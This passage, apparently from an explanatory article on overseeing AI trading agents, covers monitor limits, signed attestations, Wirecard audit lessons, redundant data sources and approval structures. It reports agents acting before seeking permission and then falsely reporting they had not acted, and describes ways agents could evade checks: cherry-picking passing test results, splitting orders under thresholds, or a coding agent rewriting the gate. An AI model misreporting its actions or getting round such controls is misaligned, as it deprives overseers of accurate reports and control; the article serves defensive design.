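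The proof follows the task step by step. Both versions start with the same text, so the model is equally likely to choose any given first action in either. The tools then return the same result, so the text is still identical before the second action, and this continues until a result contains the fact. The monitor's verdict depends only on the text, so it flags actions equally often in both versions. If it flags 60% of the forbidden actions, it also flags 60% of the permitted ones. A more capable monitor would have the same problem, and so would one that reads the model's internal state, because the model computes that state from the same text.

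Suppose the feed lists the investor's fund as short-term government debt. The entry may be correct, or the fund may hold mostly shares. In both cases the agent reads the same entry, gives the same reasons and proposes the same order for 40,000 euros, so the monitor cannot tell which is true.

Real cases are rarely this simple. If a supposed debt fund's price rises and falls with the stock market, that is suspicious, and a monitor that reads the price history may do better than chance. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the price history differs between the two versions. But such a hint is weaker evidence than a list of the fund's holdings.

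Fayyazi and colleagues tested monitors on 24 kinds of task with simulated tools and four open-weight models. In one task, the agent has to cut a monthly cloud computing bill from $8,240 to below $5,000. Switching off a group of test machines would save $3,400, but in the version where this is forbidden, the machines' record shows that another team has reserved them and that nobody may stop them.

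The researchers measured how often a monitor rated a forbidden action as more suspicious than a permitted one, where guessing gives 50%. It did this 48–51% of the time for actions the agent took before seeing the decisive fact, and 77–95% of the time for actions the agent took afterwards. The first result is expected from how they built the tasks, so it mainly confirms that the two versions had no accidental differences.

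Their remedy is to fetch the fact before acting. This doesn't guarantee compliance, since the four models still broke the rule in 2–13% of runs after reading the fact. But once the fact is in the context, a check can use it. Fayyazi and colleagues built a gate that reads the model's internal state before each action. At the first suspicious action, the gate adjusts that state and makes the model try again. It refers later suspicious actions to a simulated approver. They replayed 100 tasks from just before a forbidden action. Gemma-4 went on to break the rule in 70% of them without the gate and 9% with it. gpt-oss improved much less, from 78% to 60%.

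The internal signal reflects whether the agent treats an action as allowed, which may differ from whether it is allowed. When attackers planted instructions that appeared to come from the user, the agent accepted them as genuine and the signal did not flag them. The researchers had to recalibrate the signal on 29 tasks from that benchmark before it caught such attacks. An agent that has accepted the label "debt fund" would likewise give no internal sign that anything was wrong.

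The timing of a permission request also matters. Some agents acted first and then asked permission as if they had not yet done anything. In the cloud example, one agent stopped the machines, asked the owner for permission, was refused, and then reported that it had been unable to stop them. Across 1,081 violations, the final report was false in 70% of cases with such a late request and in 8% of the others. One model that often asked late and often misreported accounts for much of that gap. Within the same model and type of task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely when the agent asked late.

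### Signed statements for a single action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a way to fetch facts before an action and prove where they came from. The idea comes from professional life. Before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, other bodies have to vouch for the patient's record, the check for drug interactions and the doctor's licence, but nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning.

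In his design, the agent first declares what it intends to do. A central program, the gate, replies with a random identifier for the request and a list of the facts it needs confirmed. The agent then contacts a separate source for each fact. The source checks the fact and signs an attestation, a statement that the fact holds for this request. The attestation contains the identifier, the source's name and an expiry time. The agent delivers it to the gate but cannot forge or edit it, because only the source has the signing key.

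One of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples is an agent that wants to release a new version of a program to its users.

| Source | Facts it signs | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Test system | Whether the tests passed, and how much of the code they ran | All passed, and they ran at least 80% of the code |
| Code review system | Number of approvals and unanswered comments | At least two approvals and no unanswered comments |
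| Security scanner | Number of serious weaknesses | None rated high or critical |

The gate checks each signature, compares the identifiers, and rejects the request if an attestation has expired or is missing. It then applies the conditions as a fixed rule. The gate refuses requests by default, so it holds the release if the security scanner is out of service.

In the paper's sample attestation, the test system signs the request identifier and the test results, but not which version of the program it tested. If the agent tells the test system which version to test, the agent could name an older version that passes. Each source should therefore also sign a description of what it examined.

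Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but reports no measurements, so nobody knows how much delay the design would add in practice or how many bad actions it would stop.

### Asking about the investor's fund

The investor's firm can ask two parties about the fund: the issuer, which runs it, and the depositary, usually a bank, which keeps its assets. The issuer knows the portfolio best, but it earns fees when people buy the fund. The depositary has its own records and less to gain from the sale, although the issuer usually chooses it and the fund pays it.

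The feed lists the fund as government debt, and on that information alone the gate would approve the order for 40,000 euros. But the firm requires an attestation for large purchases, and the depositary signs one stating that shares make up 80% of the fund. The order would take the investor to 41% in shares, so the gate blocks it. Because the feed and the depositary disagree, the firm should also hold other clients' orders for the same fund until it knows why.

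The attestation should contain the fund's identification number, the date of the holdings and the identifier of the order. The question also has to match the mandate. A fund can own shares through other funds or use derivatives that track share prices, and a plain list of what the depositary holds may miss both.

Some time always passes between the check and the purchase. Suppose the agent proposes 12,500 euros instead, which brings the investor to exactly 30%. If the fund's managers raise its share content from 80% to 82% before the order goes through, she ends up at 30.1%. The expiry time limits this risk but does not remove it. For facts that can change suddenly, such as whether a doctor still has a licence, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short expiry or a second check just before the action. For a fund, it is simpler to leave a margin. If the fund's own rules allow at most 85% in shares,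 the gate can use that figure and approve up to about 11,760 euros (10,000 / 0.85).

Each attestation also takes time and costs money. To buy the same fund for forty clients, the agent needs forty attestations with the same content. The firm could instead ask the depositary for one signed and dated list of holdings each day. The list wouldn't be tied to a single order, but that matters little here because the fund's holdings don't depend on who buys it. A manager's approval does need to be tied to a single order, or the agent could reuse it for another client's order.

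The design assumes honest sources. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, the gate can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than developers of AI agents have.

### How auditors ask

Auditors check whether a company has the money its books show in a bank account by asking the bank directly, because the bank is better placed to know. They call this confirmation. *AS 2310* contains the current confirmation rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The rules apply to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash that a third party holds, auditors must either obtain confirmation or look directly at the third party's own records.

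The auditor has to choose what to confirm, send the request and receive the reply without going through the company. If the reply goes to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the source to send it again. Auditors can use an electronic service to carry the messages, but not if the company can override the service's controls. Before the PCAOB adopted these rules, it had taken enforcement action over auditors who failed to keep control of the process, according to the Federal Register (2023).

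This is stricter than Salfeld-Nebgen's design, in which the agent collects the statements itself. A signature stops the agent from changing a reply but not from choosing among several. Suppose a faulty program passes an unreliable test 20% of the time. An agent that runs the test five times has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), and it can submit the pass and discard the other results. The firm can prevent this by having the gate send the requests and receive the replies.

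Other parts of the standard also carry over to agents:

- Auditors must take into account anything they know about a source's objectivity, including pressure to give a misleading answer.
- A blank form, on which the source fills in the amount itself, may give more reliable evidence than a form that already shows the amount. The gate should therefore ask what percentage of the fund is in shares, and not whether the figure of zero is correct.
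- Some requests ask for a reply only if the source disagrees. The PCAOB does not accept these as sufficient on their own, because silence may only mean that nobody read the letter.
- A spoken answer counts as no answer. The auditor has to follow up and, if necessary, find other evidence, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website.

### False confirmations at Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main share index. In June 2020 it announced that 1.9 billion euros was missing. It had claimed to hold the money in escrow accounts, in which a third party looks after money on behalf of others. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the announcement was the final trigger for Wirecard's insolvency.

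Some of the evidence for that kind of money came from Citadelle, an accounting firm in Singapore. Between March 2016 and April 2018, its director, R Shanmugaratnam, issued 13 letters for Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors, stating that Citadelle held more than 1.1 billion euros for Wirecard. Citadelle had no such accounts or balances, as the Singapore Police Force (2022) stated while the case was still in progress.

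The court found that Shanmugaratnam intended to deceive, and that he wrote the letters to keep up a business relationship with two Wirecard executives and a British businessman, James O'Sullivan. In January 2026 it sentenced him to 10 years in prison and O'Sullivan, who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half. Both said they would appeal, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). Citing media reports, The Week's *Indian-origin Singaporean sentenced to 10 yrs in connection with Wirecard AG fraud* (2026) reports that both men took instructions from senior Wirecard executives. If so, the people whose accounts needed checking were directing the outside source.

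A source can also be careless. The Singapore Police Force (2024) reported that a director of another Singapore firm admitted signing seven similar letters at Shanmugaratnam's request without trying to check the balances in his own firm's bank account.

The German parliament's inquiry into Wirecard's collapse appointed investigators to examine the files of the company's auditor, EY. Their findings are in Rödl & Partner's *Wirecard-Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021). In March 2017, EY warned that it would qualify its opinion on the 2016 accounts unless it received evidence on more than 20 open questions, many of which concerned a whistleblower's allegations of fraud. EY received mainly statements from Wirecard's management board, which the allegations implicated. It approved the group's accounts without qualification on 5 April.

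The day before, EY had received confirmations for two debts to Wirecard's Singapore subsidiary, worth about 6.2 million euros together. The person who signed one of them also held a post at PayEasy, a business partner of Wirecard. The investigators found no sign in the files that EY had questioned the quality of its outside sources, but they had only a month and relied on EY's written records. They did not judge the audits as a whole. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY 500,000 euros over its audits for 2016 to 2018 and barred it from taking new public-interest clients for two years, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*.

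Digital signatures would not have exposed the false figures in Citadelle's letters, because its director could have signed them with the firm's genuine key. Directly checking the records of the bank that supposedly held the money would have been a stronger test. The investor's firm can likewise ask for the depositary's record of the assets instead of a letter from the issuer. It can also require each source to state what it checked, so that nobody signs a figure just because someone else supplied it.

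### Choosing which facts to confirm

No firm can confirm everything, so it needs a procedure for choosing.

1. List the facts that the gate uses for its verdict, and who supplies each one.
2. Work out how wrong each fact would have to be to change the verdict. If no plausible error would change it, leave the fact alone.
3. Compare the expected saving with the cost. The saving is the chance that the fact is wrong, times the loss it would cause, times the chance that the source would reveal the error.
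4. Look for a source that knows the fact first-hand, gains nothing from a particular answer and will reply directly to the gate.
5. Decide in advance how long a reply remains valid and what happens if none arrives.

The second step removes many orders from the list. For example, an order of up to 10,000 euros cannot break the investor's limit, whatever the fund contains. The table applies this step to the order for 40,000 euros.

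| Fact used for the 40,000-euro order | Error that would change the verdict | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of the order | None, because the gate passes on exactly the amount it checked | Not needed |
| 50,000 euros already in shares | She really has more than 60,000 euros in shares | With the broker, once a day for all clients |
| Limit of 30% | The signed mandate sets a limit below 25% | With the investor, whenever the firm enters or changes the limit |
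| No shares in the fund | Shares make up more than 25% of it | With the depositary, before the order goes through |

For the third step, suppose one entry in 200 in the feed is badly wrong, a mistaken purchase would cost 3,000 euros to put right, and the depositary would reveal 90% of such errors. The expected saving is 0.005 × 3,000 × 0.9 = 13.50 euros, so an attestation that costs 2 euros is worth having. The firm can improve its estimate of the error rate by recording how often the depositary and the feed disagree.

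If the depositary doesn't reply in time, the gate can treat the fund as if it held only shares and let the agent buy up to 10,000 euros of it, instead of refusing the purchase altogether.

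## What the checks miss when their data is false

Suppose the firm has not asked the depositary about the investor's fund. The data feed lists it as a debt fund with no shares, but shares make up 80% of it. When the agent proposes to buy 40,000 euros' worth, the gate counts no new shares, calculates that shares would be 25% of the investor's money, and approves the order. The broker's record matches the authorisation, and every hash in the log is correct. An auditor who reruns the decision from the saved inputs also gets 25%. The monitor raises no alarm, because the agent behaved as it does when it buys a real debt fund. The investor now has 82,000 euros in shares, which is 41% of her money.

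In these failures, the check itself works and only its data is false. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) proposes a design in which a single layer decides what agents may do. He argues that no other layer can widen those permissions by itself, but only as long as intact components certify the data that the deciding layer receives.

Real funds have carried misleading labels. *Don't Take Their Word for It* (Chen, Cohen and Gurun, 2021) compared what bond funds claimed to hold with the holdings they published, and found that up to 31.4% of the funds had a safer label than their holdings justified. According to an earlier version of the study (Cohen, 2019), the rating firm Morningstar relied on what the funds themselves reported. The Retirement Income Journal noted that Morningstar published a response to the findings. Holding riskier bonds than claimed is a milder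 error than listing a share fund as a debt fund.

The study also suggests that an agent may meet these errors more often than their overall frequency implies. The mislabelled funds appeared to outperform the safer funds in their group, and they received more stars from Morningstar and more money from investors. An agent that looks for the best returns among funds labelled safe would favour them too. Suppose one entry in 200 is wrong, but the agent is ten times as likely to choose a mislabelled fund as a correctly labelled one. Mislabelled funds then make up nearly 5% of its purchases (0.05 / 1.045) instead of 0.5%.

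### Four ways the data can be false

What the firm can detect depends on who has the false figure. The table follows the investor's order for 40,000 euros.

| Where the false figure is | What the gate does | What can reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the agent's data, such as an old fact sheet | Calculates 41% from a correct feed and refuses | The refusal |
| In the feed that both the agent and the gate read | Calculates 25% and approves | A source that does not take its figures from the feed |
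| In data that the agent supplies to the gate | Calculates 25% and approves | A correct feed, if the gate looks up the fund there |
| In every source the firm can consult | Calculates 25% and approves | Nothing on the day, but perhaps later prices or corrected records |

An external check is most useful when only the agent has false data. Its refusals also help the firm find the fault, because a run of orders that fail for the same reason suggests the agent's source needs repair. But the gate can only check what the agent proposes. If an old fact sheet wrongly lists a good debt fund as a share fund, the agent never proposes it, the client misses out, and no check detects the error.

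The firm dealt with agent-supplied data earlier by making the gate look up the fund itself, but the gate can come to depend on the agent again indirectly. For example, the firm might later ask the agent to keep up to date the product database from which the gate takes its figures. The agent could then change the gate's verdict by making an honest mistake in an entry. The firm therefore has to review what the gate depends on each time the agent gets a new task.

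Comparing sources does not help when all of them are false. At Wirecard, both the company's own accounts and the outside confirmations were false. Brömme assumes that no single attacker controls the monitored process, all the sources of observations and the definition of what should happen. He concedes that if one attacker controls them all, his monitoring scheme gives no meaningful assurance of detection. The sources can also all be wrong without an attacker, for instance because each copies the issuer's mistaken report.

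When the agent and the gate both read the same false feed, the gate alone cannot detect the error, but comparing the feed with another source might reveal it.

### What another source can expose

Mahran proves exactly how much someone can hide by controlling one channel. A channel is anything that gives readings about a situation, such as a feed, a log or a list of holdings. Let *s* be the true situation and *s*′ a false one. Whoever controls channel *j* can make an observer mistake *s* for *s*′ if and only if

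s ≡ᵤ s′ and s ≢ⱼ s′.

The first part means that all the other channels, together called *U*, give the same readings in both situations. The second means that channel *j*'s readings differ between them. Together, they mean that the controller can hide exactly those differences that only the controlled channel shows. Mahran calls this the redundancy bound, and it builds on his rule for when a new monitor adds anything.

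The other channels show their true readings, so the observer rejects every situation that doesn't match them. The controller can pass off any remaining situation as the truth by making channel *j* show what it would show in that situation, because no other channel contradicts it.

Mahran considers an AI model that controls one channel, such as its written reasoning. But the proof depends only on the readings, so it applies equally to a data supplier. It also covers accidents, because whoever controls the channel could have chosen the same mistaken entry.

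In the investor's order, the fund actually holds 80% in shares, but a false feed entry can present it as a debt fund with none. The firm's other channels, such as the order form and her account balance, give the same readings in both cases, so they don't reveal the difference. If the firm adds a second source that reports only whether a fund is more than half shares, that source will contradict the feed, and the gate can hold the order.

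If shares made up 40% of the fund instead, the second source would still report less than half, which also fits a debt fund. The order would add 16,000 euros in shares and take the investor to 33%, but the comparison would not reveal a problem. When choosing a second source, the firm should therefore check whether it distinguishes funds above the relevant limit from funds below it. For this order, the limit is 25% of the fund.

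The bound holds under two conditions, and firms can easily fail to meet either. The first is that somebody has to compare the channels. If the firm's auditors receive the depositary's list every month while the gate reads only the feed, a contradiction between the two can go unnoticed. The mislabelled bond funds are a real example, since their published holdings were available all along.

The other channels also have to keep showing their true readings, whatever happens on the controlled one. If a second supplier fills gaps in its records from the first supplier's feed, one false entry in that feed changes both suppliers' records. Mahran notes that interference that spreads to another channel can also help the check, because it may create a visible contradiction.

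Even when both conditions hold, comparing two sources shows only that they disagree. The gate still doesn't know which of them is right.

### How well monitors notice false content

A second source costs money, so a firm may hope that its monitor will detect bad data without one. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested this with monitors that learn only from successful runs and raise an alarm when a run departs from the usual pattern. The basic version uses signals such as which tools the agent calls, how long they take, the model's confidence in its words and a numerical summary of each step's text. An extended version adds nine features of the content that tools return, including whether it is relevant to the query, whether its format is valid and whether it contains unusual characters.

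The comparison used 874 runs from ten datasets. Each run contained a deliberate fault that began partway through. In some runs, a tool returned the wrong document or garbled data. In others, the agent itself malfunctioned, for example by repeating itself or drifting from its goal.

| Type of fault | Runs | Caught by the basic monitor | Caught with content features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted content | 313 | 27% | 58% |
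| Faulty behaviour | 561 | 74% | 79% |

With the best of three ways to combine the signals, adding the content features let the monitor catch 96 more cases of corrupted content, and it still caught every case it had caught without them. With the other two, the monitor caught 45% and 32% of corrupted content.

Dubey set the alarm thresholds to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, but does not report how many occurred in this comparison. The rates were higher in other tests. One monitor wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%), and the rate was 36% in another test where the agent's model was set to give more random answers.

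The extended monitor improved mostly at catching damage that is visible in the text. It caught 90% of 58 runs with garbled data, compared with 7% and 14% for two basic versions. Dubey concludes that no monitor of this kind can detect a number that is wrong but well formed, and that the firm needs an outside reference. For example, the feed's entry for the investor's fund, "shares: 0%", is relevant, correctly formatted and free of odd characters.

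Results on other researchers' data are similar. On the public benchmark ATBench, the basic monitor caught 51% of runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of runs with inaccurate information.

Fixed rules can find some bad data more cheaply. One of Dubey's checks tests whether a result has a form the tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with one type of corrupted content, nearly always within one step. It would accept a share content of 0%, which is possible, but reject 800% or an empty field. A firm should run such a check because it costs almost nothing.

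Two other fixed checks could give false reassurance. One recalculates a total from the tool results the agent received, and the other traces every amount in the agent's text to one of those results. They catch an agent that invents a figure or adds incorrectly, but if the feed were false, they would still confirm that the investor's shares come to 25%.

Dubey also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge a sample of runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted content. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old, as are the small models that powered most of the agents, and a newer judge would probably notice more garbled data. But Fayyazi and colleagues' observability bound applies to a judge of any ability, and no judge could tell from the agent's context what the fund really holds.

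Querying the feed again doesn't help either. When Dubey had agents retry after an alarm, those with a broken tool got the same bad result.

### How many sources are enough

With three or more sources, the gate can often work out the right figure as well as detect a conflict. A simple method is to take the median, the middle reading when sorted by size. If the gate has 2*f* + 1 readings and at most *f* of them are false, the median always lies within the range of the genuine readings.

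To see why, suppose the median were higher than every honest reading. Then the median and the *f* readings above it would all be false, which makes *f* + 1 false readings, one more than the maximum. The same argument shows that the median can't be lower than every honest reading.

Suppose five sources list the fund's share content as 0%, 0%, 79%, 80% and 82%. The median is 79%, even though the two zeros are false. The average is 48%, and a gate that used it would approve a 20,000-euro order that would actually take the investor to 33% in shares. If a third source also falsely listed 0%, the median would be 0%.

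The median is guaranteed to fall within the range of the honest sources' values, but not to equal the true value. Honest sources may differ by a few points because they use holdings from different dates, so the gate still needs a small margin below the limit.

The guarantee also depends on how many sources are false at once. Suppose the gate asks five independent sources whether shares make up more than a quarter of the fund, and each gives the wrong answer for 2% of funds. A majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are wrong:

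10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078, or about 0.008%.

If all five suppliers resell figures from one upstream source, they all make the same errors, so the majority is wrong for 2% of funds. Paying for five suppliers then gives the firm no more accuracy than paying for one. The table also covers cases where only some suppliers share a source.

| Where the five suppliers get their figures | Wrong majorities per 10,000 funds |
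|---|---|
| Five separate sources | 0.8 |
| Two share a source, three are separate | 12 |
| Three share a source, two are separate | 200 |
| All five share a source | 200 |

Three suppliers with a common source form a majority of the five, so the two independent ones can never outvote them. It would be better to count the three as one. The firm would then have three separate sources, and a majority of those would be wrong for about 12 in 10,000 funds.

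To find out which suppliers share a source, the firm can ask them to state in the contract where their figures come from. It can also compare the suppliers' past errors, since two that make the same mistake and correct it on the same day probably share a source.

Engineers who control physical plants face the same problem when sensors give false readings, and they have a more general theorem about it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe a system with *p* sensors by two equations:

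x(t+1) = A x(t)
y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state of the system, such as the levels in a set of tanks, and y contains the sensor readings. A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and C describes how the sensors measure it. e is the error an attacker adds. It can be any size, but it is zero for every sensor the attacker has not compromised.

The theorem gives the redundancy needed to recover the true state from T rounds of readings when any *q* sensors may be false. Recovery is possible if and only if, for every nonzero z,

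|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q.

The vector z is the difference between two possible states, and "supp" lists the sensors where that difference shows. The condition is that any two states give different readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some point during the T rounds.

An example shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose two sensors may be false, and two possible states differ on only four sensors. If two of the four match one state and the other two match the other state, either pair could be false, and no calculation can determine which.

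So a system can never correct errors in half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems can correct errors in any number below half, which means up to two of five or six sensors and up to three of seven. They assume that the set of false sensors stays the same throughout. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves the same maximum for a method that lets the set change over time.

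If five feeds all report the same fund's share content, the condition becomes 5 > 2*q*, so the gate can correct two false feeds, as with the median. Unlike the median, the theorem also covers sensors that measure different things. For example, a known physical law can link a tank's level to the flow through its pipes, so one reading helps check the other. No law links a fund's label to its price so precisely, so the theorem helps a firm less than a factory.

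Detecting a false reading takes less redundancy than correcting it. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) defines a system's security index as the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to avoid detection. The system can always detect an attack that falsifies fewer sensors than the index, and it can also recover the true readings if the attack falsifies fewer than half that number.

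In one example, seven sensors have an index of five. The system can correct one or two false sensors. With three or four, it can detect that something is wrong but may be unable to determine the correct values. With five or more, it may not detect the problem at all.

When all the sources report the same fact, the index is the number of sources. The firm therefore needs *f* + 1 sources to detect up to *f* false ones, and 2*f* + 1 to continue buying with the right figure. Two sources are enough to protect the investor from one false feed if the firm refuses the order whenever they disagree. A third source would often let the purchase go ahead.

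Tang and colleagues assume that readings have no ordinary measurement error. Real feeds round their figures and update them on different days, so the gate has to tolerate small differences. A false figure within that tolerance will get through.

### Limiting the harm without trusted data

Even when the firm does not know that a label is false, it can also limit the damage by relying on facts the label does not affect, such as the size of the order, the time and the client's existing holdings.

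The table compares several such controls with a second source. The comparison is based on 10,000 hypothetical orders of 40,000 euros each, all from clients in the investor's position and all for funds that the feed lists as debt. One label in 200 is false, so 50 of the orders are for funds with 80% in shares. The second source is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the feed. The supplier corrects half of its errors within five days, and 4% of the funds don't allow daily sales.

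| Control | Orders that break the limit | The same, if every source repeats the error | Cost to the 9,950 good orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | None |
| Cap of 10,000 euros on unconfirmed funds | 0 | 0 | All shrink to a quarter of their size |
| Five-day wait | 25 | 50 | All go through five days late |
| Only funds that allow daily sales | 48, which the firm can sell quickly | 48, which the firm can sell quickly | 398 refused |
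| Price alarm after the purchase | 50, some for a shorter time | 50, some for a shorter time | None refused, but some false alarms |
| Refusal when two sources conflict | 1 | 50 | 199 refused |

The exposure cap is the only control in the table that stops every breach even when all the sources are wrong. The gate already falls back on this cap when the depositary doesn't reply in time. It is also the most restrictive control, since a client who wants a genuine debt fund has to leave 30,000 euros in cash until someone confirms what the fund holds. A cap of 20,000 euros would leave only 20,000 in cash, but a fund made up entirely of shares would bring her to 35% in shares.

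The cap has to cover all of a client's unconfirmed funds together. If it applied to each fund separately, the agent could put 10,000 euros into each of four mislabelled funds. If each fund held 80% shares, the investor would end up with 41% in shares, the same as with the single large order. The firm may also want to cap the total its clients hold in any one unconfirmed fund, so that a single false label can't affect hundreds of people.

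The calculation still relies on data about the investor's holdings. A flat limit on the size of each order doesn't need that data, but it gives weaker protection because it doesn't account for how close she already is to 30%.

Delaying an order helps only if better information arrives in the meantime and the gate looks up the fund again before releasing the order. Suppose, as before, that a mistaken purchase costs 3,000 euros to put right. A five-day wait then saves an average of 7.50 euros per order (0.005 × 0.5 × 3,000). If the fund pays 3% a year and the investor's cash earns nothing, the wait costs her about 16 euros, so it isn't worth it. If nobody could reverse the transfer and all 40,000 euros were at stake, the wait would save an average of 100 euros and would be worth it.

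If the firm buys only funds that it can sell on any working day, it can correct a mistake soon after finding it. This rules out some good investments, such as property funds that require months of notice. Selling also doesn't recover what the client has already lost. If share prices fall 10% before anyone notices the false label, the investor loses about 3,200 euros on the 32,000 euros of shares she didn't know she had.

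Buying in stages limits that loss. The agent could invest 10,000 euros now and another 10,000 in each of the next three months. If the error is found within the first month, the investor has only 8,000 euros too much in shares, and her total is 29%, still within her limit. Buying in stages costs about 150 euros in missed interest at 3% a year, plus any fees for the extra orders.

**Comparison with outcomes.** The price of a short-term government debt fund barely moves on most days. If share prices fall by 3% in a day, a fund labelled as government debt but with 80% in shares will fall by about 2.4%. An alarm set at a 1% fall would catch it, provided the price and the label come from different suppliers. In a calm market, the alarm might stay silent for months. It will also go off for genuine debt funds, for example when a fund pays out income and its price drops by the same amount.

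The alarm should go off for large rises as well as falls. The mislabelled bond funds that Chen and colleagues studied appeared to outperform their peers, so a firm that investigates only disappointing funds would be slow to find them.

With an independent second source, refusing orders when the sources conflict stops 49 of the 50 bad orders and holds up only 2% of the good ones. Someone then has to find out which source is right for each of the 248 refused orders (49 bad and 199 good), which would take almost 21 hours at five minutes each.

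Adding sources makes conflicts more frequent. If each of five independent sources was wrong 2% of the time, and the gate refused whenever any of them disagreed with the rest, it would refuse 9.6% of orders (1 − 0.98⁵). Staff who face that many refusals will be tempted to override them or drop the source that disagrees most often, even though it may be the only one that is right. A majority vote avoids most of these refusals but occasionally approves an order that one source had correctly flagged.

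A firm can combine these controls so that they interfere with fewer good orders. The investor's agent could buy 10,000 euros of the fund at once, and the gate could release the other 30,000 when a second source confirms the feed's data. Most clients would then wait only as long as the second source takes to reply. If that source copies the feed, however, it will also confirm the feed's errors, and the gate will lift the cap on the funds where the client needs it. To limit this risk, the firm can keep a looser cap even after confirmation, for example 20,000 euros in any one fund. With the mislabelled fund, the investor would then end up with 33% in shares instead of 41%.

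## Setting up oversight in a financial firm

Someone at the investor's firm has to decide how much of an unconfirmed fund the agent may buy, when to pay for the depositary's answer, and what to do when two sources disagree. Strict rules delay orders and lose sales. If the person who decides also has a sales target, the limits will probably loosen over time, even if the agent never influences them.

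### Who does what

The head of portfolio management is the natural owner of the investor's agent, as someone who knows what the agent is for and benefits from its work. The owner should answer for the agent's results but should not be able to edit the gate, because they have a stake in those results.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, recommends a similar separation. Its June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes institutions that assign the monitoring of a deployed AI system to staff who did not design or develop it, and that record who is responsible at each stage of the system's life.

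The table illustrates how an asset manager and a bank might divide the work. The amounts are hypothetical, and no regulator prescribes them.

| Job | Agent that trades for the investor | Agent that pays a bank's suppliers | Agent that makes small loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the agent and answer for its results | Head of portfolio management | Head of payment operations | Head of consumer lending |
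| Set the limits | Chief risk officer: 10,000 euros per client in unconfirmed funds, within a mandate that allows 30% in shares | Chief risk officer: 50,000 euros a day in total | Chief risk officer: 200,000 euros a day in total |
| Change the gate | Control team under the chief risk officer, two people per change | The bank's own control team, on the same terms | The bank's own control team, on the same terms |
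| Answer for the data | Data manager: what each fund holds | Data manager: suppliers' account details | Data manager: applicants' income and debts |
| Let the agent act alone | Up to 10,000 euros per client per week, in a familiar type of fund | Up to 2,000 euros per supplier per week, to a known account | Up to 1,000 euros per applicant |
| Ask one person to approve | Larger amounts, a new type of fund, or conflicting sources | Larger amounts, or a new or changed account | Larger amounts, or conflicting sources |
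| Ask two people to approve | Above 100,000 euros | Above 20,000 euros | Above 10,000 euros |
| Answer alarms and stop the agent | Duty officer in the risk function | Duty officer in the risk function | Duty officer in the risk function |
| Audit | Internal audit, every quarter | Internal audit, every quarter | Internal audit, every quarter |

The firm needs a data manager because nobody else is responsible for errors in the data feed, such as the false label on the investor's fund. The owner trusts the feed, the chief risk officer sets limits on figures that come from it, and the control team ensures that the gate calculates correctly. The data manager agrees a deadline with the supplier for correcting errors, arranges the second source, and records how often the two sources differ. When they differ on a fund, the data manager can suspend purchases of it for every client until someone finds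 out which source is right.

Reviewers should not gain from approving an order, but a portfolio manager may earn a bonus based on trading volume. For the largest orders, one of the two approvers should therefore come from outside the trading team.

A firm with ten employees can't fill all these posts. The FSB's draft expects smaller institutions to use only the practices relevant to them, or to adapt them. The same employee could reasonably manage the data and answer alarms. Owning the agent and changing the gate are the last jobs to combine, and a small firm could instead pay an outside compliance provider to approve changes to the gate.

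### Changing a limit

Portfolio managers may complain that the weekly threshold of 10,000 euros holds up too many orders, and ask for 15,000. Under the division of work in the table, the change would go through these steps:

1. The owner makes the request in writing and gives the reason.
2. The chief risk officer decides.
3. One member of the control team edits the rule, and another compares the edit with the written decision.
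4. The team reruns the past three months' orders under the old rule and the new one, and lists every order that would have gone through without approval.
5. The chief risk officer reads the list and confirms the change or withdraws it.
6. The gate starts using the new rule and records its version number with each verdict.

The fourth step lists the actual orders that a higher threshold would exempt from review. The list may show, for instance, that most of these orders are for one kind of fund that reviewers often question. The firm could then raise the threshold for other funds only.

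One person should be able to lower a limit immediately. If the duty officer suspects that a fund's label is wrong, waiting for a second signature could let more orders through. Raising the limit again should require two people.

Although the trading agent has no access to the gate, a coding agent that maintains the firm's software could rewrite it while fixing something else. The gate's code therefore belongs in a separate store that no agent can write to.

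### Thresholds and split orders

The FSB's draft mentions human approval, or dual authorisation by two people, for agents' financial transactions above a certain value. A threshold that applies to each transaction separately is easy to get round. If an order for 40,000 euros of a fund needs a manager's approval, the investor's agent can instead place four orders for 10,000 euros, none of which exceeds the threshold.

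The agent may split orders without trying to evade the rule. It may have found that small orders go through faster, or it may have a good reason, such as getting a better price. The table's threshold therefore applies to a client's total for the week, so the second order of 10,000 euros would wait for approval.

An agent could still buy 10,000 euros' worth each week for four weeks, so the 30% limit and the cap on unconfirmed funds must apply to everything the investor holds rather than reset each week.

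Totals per client also fail to catch purchases spread across many clients. If the agent buys 10,000 euros of the same mislabelled fund for each of forty clients, it spends 400,000 euros without approval. A further threshold of 100,000 euros a day for any one fund would send the eleventh order to a manager.

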